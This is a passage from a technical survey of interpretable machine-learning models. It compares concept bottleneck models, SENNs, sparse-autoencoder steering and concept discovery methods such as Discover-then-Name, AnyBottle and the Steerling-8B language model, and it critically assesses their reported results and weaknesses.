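Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on this test. Instructing the model to include the concept worked best, beating LoRA, which trains a small addition to the network's weights.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the test was unfair to sparse autoencoders because it relied on existing descriptions of the dictionary entries and used one steering strength for all of them. They instead name the entries using labelled data from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts by topic. For each entry, they calculate what share of a post activates it, and predict a tag when that share exceeds a threshold. For example, if there are 50 baseball posts and this rule selects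 50 posts for the tag "baseball", 40 of them correctly, then precision, recall and the F1 score are all 0.8.

They adjust this score so that rare and common tags are comparable, discard entries with little influence on the model's output, and keep the 50 best matches. They also choose a separate steering strength for each entry. With these changes, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA but still did worse than prompting.

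The reply shows that a poor name can make a useful entry look useless, but it covers only the best matches in a large dictionary, so it does not show that a typical entry steers well. The dictionary may also have no entry for the concept someone wants to steer towards, whereas labelled examples allow training for any chosen concept. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison, since developers train these models to follow instructions, but it is still the comparison that matters to someone who only wants the model to mention baseball. The case for sparse autoencoders depends on what they reveal about the model's internal concepts, which prompting does not show.

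### Adding unlabelled concepts to a labelled bottleneck

One way to combine the two approaches is to keep the labelled concepts and let the network learn others for whatever they miss. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, do this by joining a bottleneck to a SENN. The answer is

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀc(x)

where c(x) lists the labelled and unlabelled concept values together, and θ(x) holds a relevance for each of them. Labels train the first group. For the second, the model replaces SENN's decoder with a network that has to tell whether a list of concept values and a set of activations come from the same image. This encourages the values to preserve information about the image without having to redraw it. The stability penalty works with these activations instead of pixels, which makes its table of slopes about 70 times smaller for the bird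 photographs. The original SENN could not run on images of this size in their experiments.

| Model | Labelled concepts | Unlabelled concepts | Birds identified correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled bottleneck | 112 | 0 | 80.1 |
| Adapted SENN | 0 | 256 | 80.9 |
| Combined model | 112 | 16 | 81.7 |
| Combined model | 112 | 144 | 82.3 |

The combined model also predicted the labelled concepts slightly better than the bottleneck did, with a typical error of 0.028 instead of 0.031. Unlike the bottleneck, it has both additional concepts and weights that vary from image to image, so some of the improvement may come from the weights rather than the concepts.

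The varying weights make the labels much less useful. As in a SENN, no single weight for "black bill" applies to every bird, and correcting the concept's value does not update the relevances. The side channel that Havasi and colleagues added to a hard bottleneck avoids this problem because its unlabelled concepts do not change the weights of the labelled ones.

### Splitting broad labels into finer concepts

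Labels can also guide the search for new concepts. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, first train a concept embedding model with broad labels such as "contains vegetables". They then train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of all the images in which the model detects vegetables. Some of the autoencoder's entries may mean "contains onions" or "contains carrots". These entries become labels for a new model, which predicts both the broad and the finer concepts.

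On five datasets, the researchers compared the new concepts with labels withheld from training. On average, the model ranked an image with the concept above one without it 85 to 93 percent of the time. These figures are skewed upward because they include only discovered concepts that already matched a withheld label fairly well.

In a user study with ImageNet photographs, 20 people judged concept names assigned automatically with CLIP. They found that the name fitted the broader concept in 68 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for random words, and that the image fitted the name in 55 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent for random images. These rates are far above the random baselines, but people still rejected 39 percent of the images as examples of the named concept.

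Users can correct concepts at both levels, and corrections to the finer ones usually improved accuracy. However, marking one finer concept as present marks all the others under the same broad concept as absent, so confirming that an image contains onions would mark carrots as absent. The rule that predicts the answer is linear and the same for every image, but it weights each number in an embedding separately, so "contains onions" has no single weight.

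### Discovering concepts first and naming them later

Discover-then-Name, which Rao and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no concept labels. It finds 6,144 concepts by training a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image representations, before anyone chooses a task. CLIP represents images and words in the same space, so the method can name each concept after a nearby word. A linear predictor then learns the classes from the concept values.

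Unlike a SENN, this model applies one rule to every image. People can also change a concept's value and see how the answer changes, but they have to rely on names that no one has checked against labels. If a concept called "stripes" also responds to fences, setting it to zero removes the evidence of both. This concern is realistic because the benchmark found visually separate groups for most of the model's concepts on everyday photographs.

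*AnyBottle* addresses the length of such lists. It trains an ordinary classifier, the teacher, and then selects discovered concepts one at a time to reproduce the teacher's answers. In each round, it fits a linear formula to the teacher's scores and calculates the remaining errors R. It looks for parts of the worst-predicted images that the teacher relies on but the smaller model misses, and considers only the concepts active there. It then adds the concept with the highest value of

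‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖

where cⱼ lists the values of concept j for all the images. Suppose the formula's score for "golf ball" is 3 points too low on two images and correct on two others. A concept with the value 1 on just the first two images scores 6/1.41 = 4.2, while one with the value 1 on all four scores 6/2 = 3. The first is more useful because it is active only where the formula needs correcting. In one actual run, the fifteenth round added a concept for small spheres, which improved the recognition of golf balls.

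On average across six image datasets, the method needed 145 concepts and came within 0.4 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy, while random selection needed 231 and fell 2.1 points short. On news articles, using 94 concepts gave the same accuracy as using all 31,477 active dictionary entries, about 90.4 percent. Skin lesions were harder, and the method needed 135 concepts just to reach 90 percent of its own final accuracy. Discover-then-Name came closer to its teacher's accuracy there, but used about ten times as many concepts.

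The model can answer from the first few concepts in its list and add more only when its confidence is low. It was more than 90 percent confident about one image of a gorilla after two concepts, but needed 14 to reach 95 percent for a polar bear. The linear rule is fixed, but correcting the third concept has no effect if the model stops after two. The selection method rewards agreement with the teacher model rather than correctness. If the teacher recognises golf balls partly by the grass around them, the bottleneck may reproduce that shortcut, although a short list of concepts makes the shortcut easier to notice.

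### A language model with named and unnamed concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build both kinds of concept into Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. They object that methods which look for concepts after training may find ones that the model never uses. Just before its final layer, Steerling-8B therefore divides its internal state h into three parts:

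h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, adds up the directions of the labelled concepts, each multiplied by its current value. The second, û, does the same for a much larger set of unlabelled concepts, and ε is whatever remains. Since the final layer is linear, the score of each possible next word y splits in the same way:

score of y = k̂ᵀW_y + ûᵀW_y + εᵀW_y

where W_y holds the final layer's weights for that word.

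An automatic system called Atlas supplied the labels. It collected tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). In a blind test, people rated from 1 to 5 how well names fitted the words typical of a concept. Atlas's names averaged 3.98, and names written by other people averaged 3.50.

Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments with smaller models, adding the concepts reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. This is good evidence that a large model can have such a structure and remain useful.

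Madsen and colleagues emphasise that the division of each score is exact, but this is little evidence that the concepts are meaningful. The remainder ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, so the three parts would add up to h even if the concepts were meaningless. Training has to make the concepts matter, so it sometimes removes the remainder, and it fits the unlabelled concepts to capture what the labelled ones miss.

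The researchers measure how well this works by the share of a word's score that comes from concepts, ignoring plus and minus signs. If the labelled concepts contribute 6 points, the unlabelled ones −5 and the remainder 1, the share is 11/12, or 92 percent. But the word's total score is only 2, and half of that comes from the remainder. The measure also counts labelled and unlabelled concepts equally, so a model that used no labelled concepts could still reach 100 percent.

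Users can push the model's text towards or away from a discovered or labelled concept by changing the model's internal state. However, suppressing a labelled concept such as "sports" may leave information about sports in the unlabelled part, because training penalises only linear relationships between the two parts. Quantities can be related without being linearly correlated. For example, a quantity that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 determines its square completely but has no correlation with it.

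The last step is still a global rule, because a given concept value adds the same amount to a given word's score in every sentence. The rule explains a prediction verbally only to the extent that named concepts account for the score, and it doesn't explain how the rest of the network computes the concepts' values.

### The three basic designs side by side

The combined models inherit strengths and weaknesses from three simpler designs:

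| | SENN | Bottleneck with discovered concepts | Bottleneck with labelled concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Label cost** | No concept labels, but people have to interpret the concepts afterwards | No concept labels, but people or another model have to name the concepts afterwards | A label for every concept in every training example, more than 500,000 for the birds |
| **Fixed rule from concepts to answer** | No, the relevances change with each input | Usually, often with one linear formula | Yes, and people can read it if it is linear |
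| **Meaning of the concepts** | Unknown at first; prototypes give clues | Unknown at first; names may not fit, and another training run may find other concepts | Chosen in advance, but the predicted values may not match it |
| **Interventions** | Correcting a value does not update the relevances, and the values may barely matter | Useful once someone has checked what a concept means | Usually improve the answer, unless the model relies on leakage |
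| **Known failures** | Equal concept values can give different answers, and small changes to an image can change its concepts | One concept can have several meanings, lists can be very long, and the concepts can preserve a network's shortcuts | Leakage, poor spatial grounding, features memorised by class, and missing concepts |
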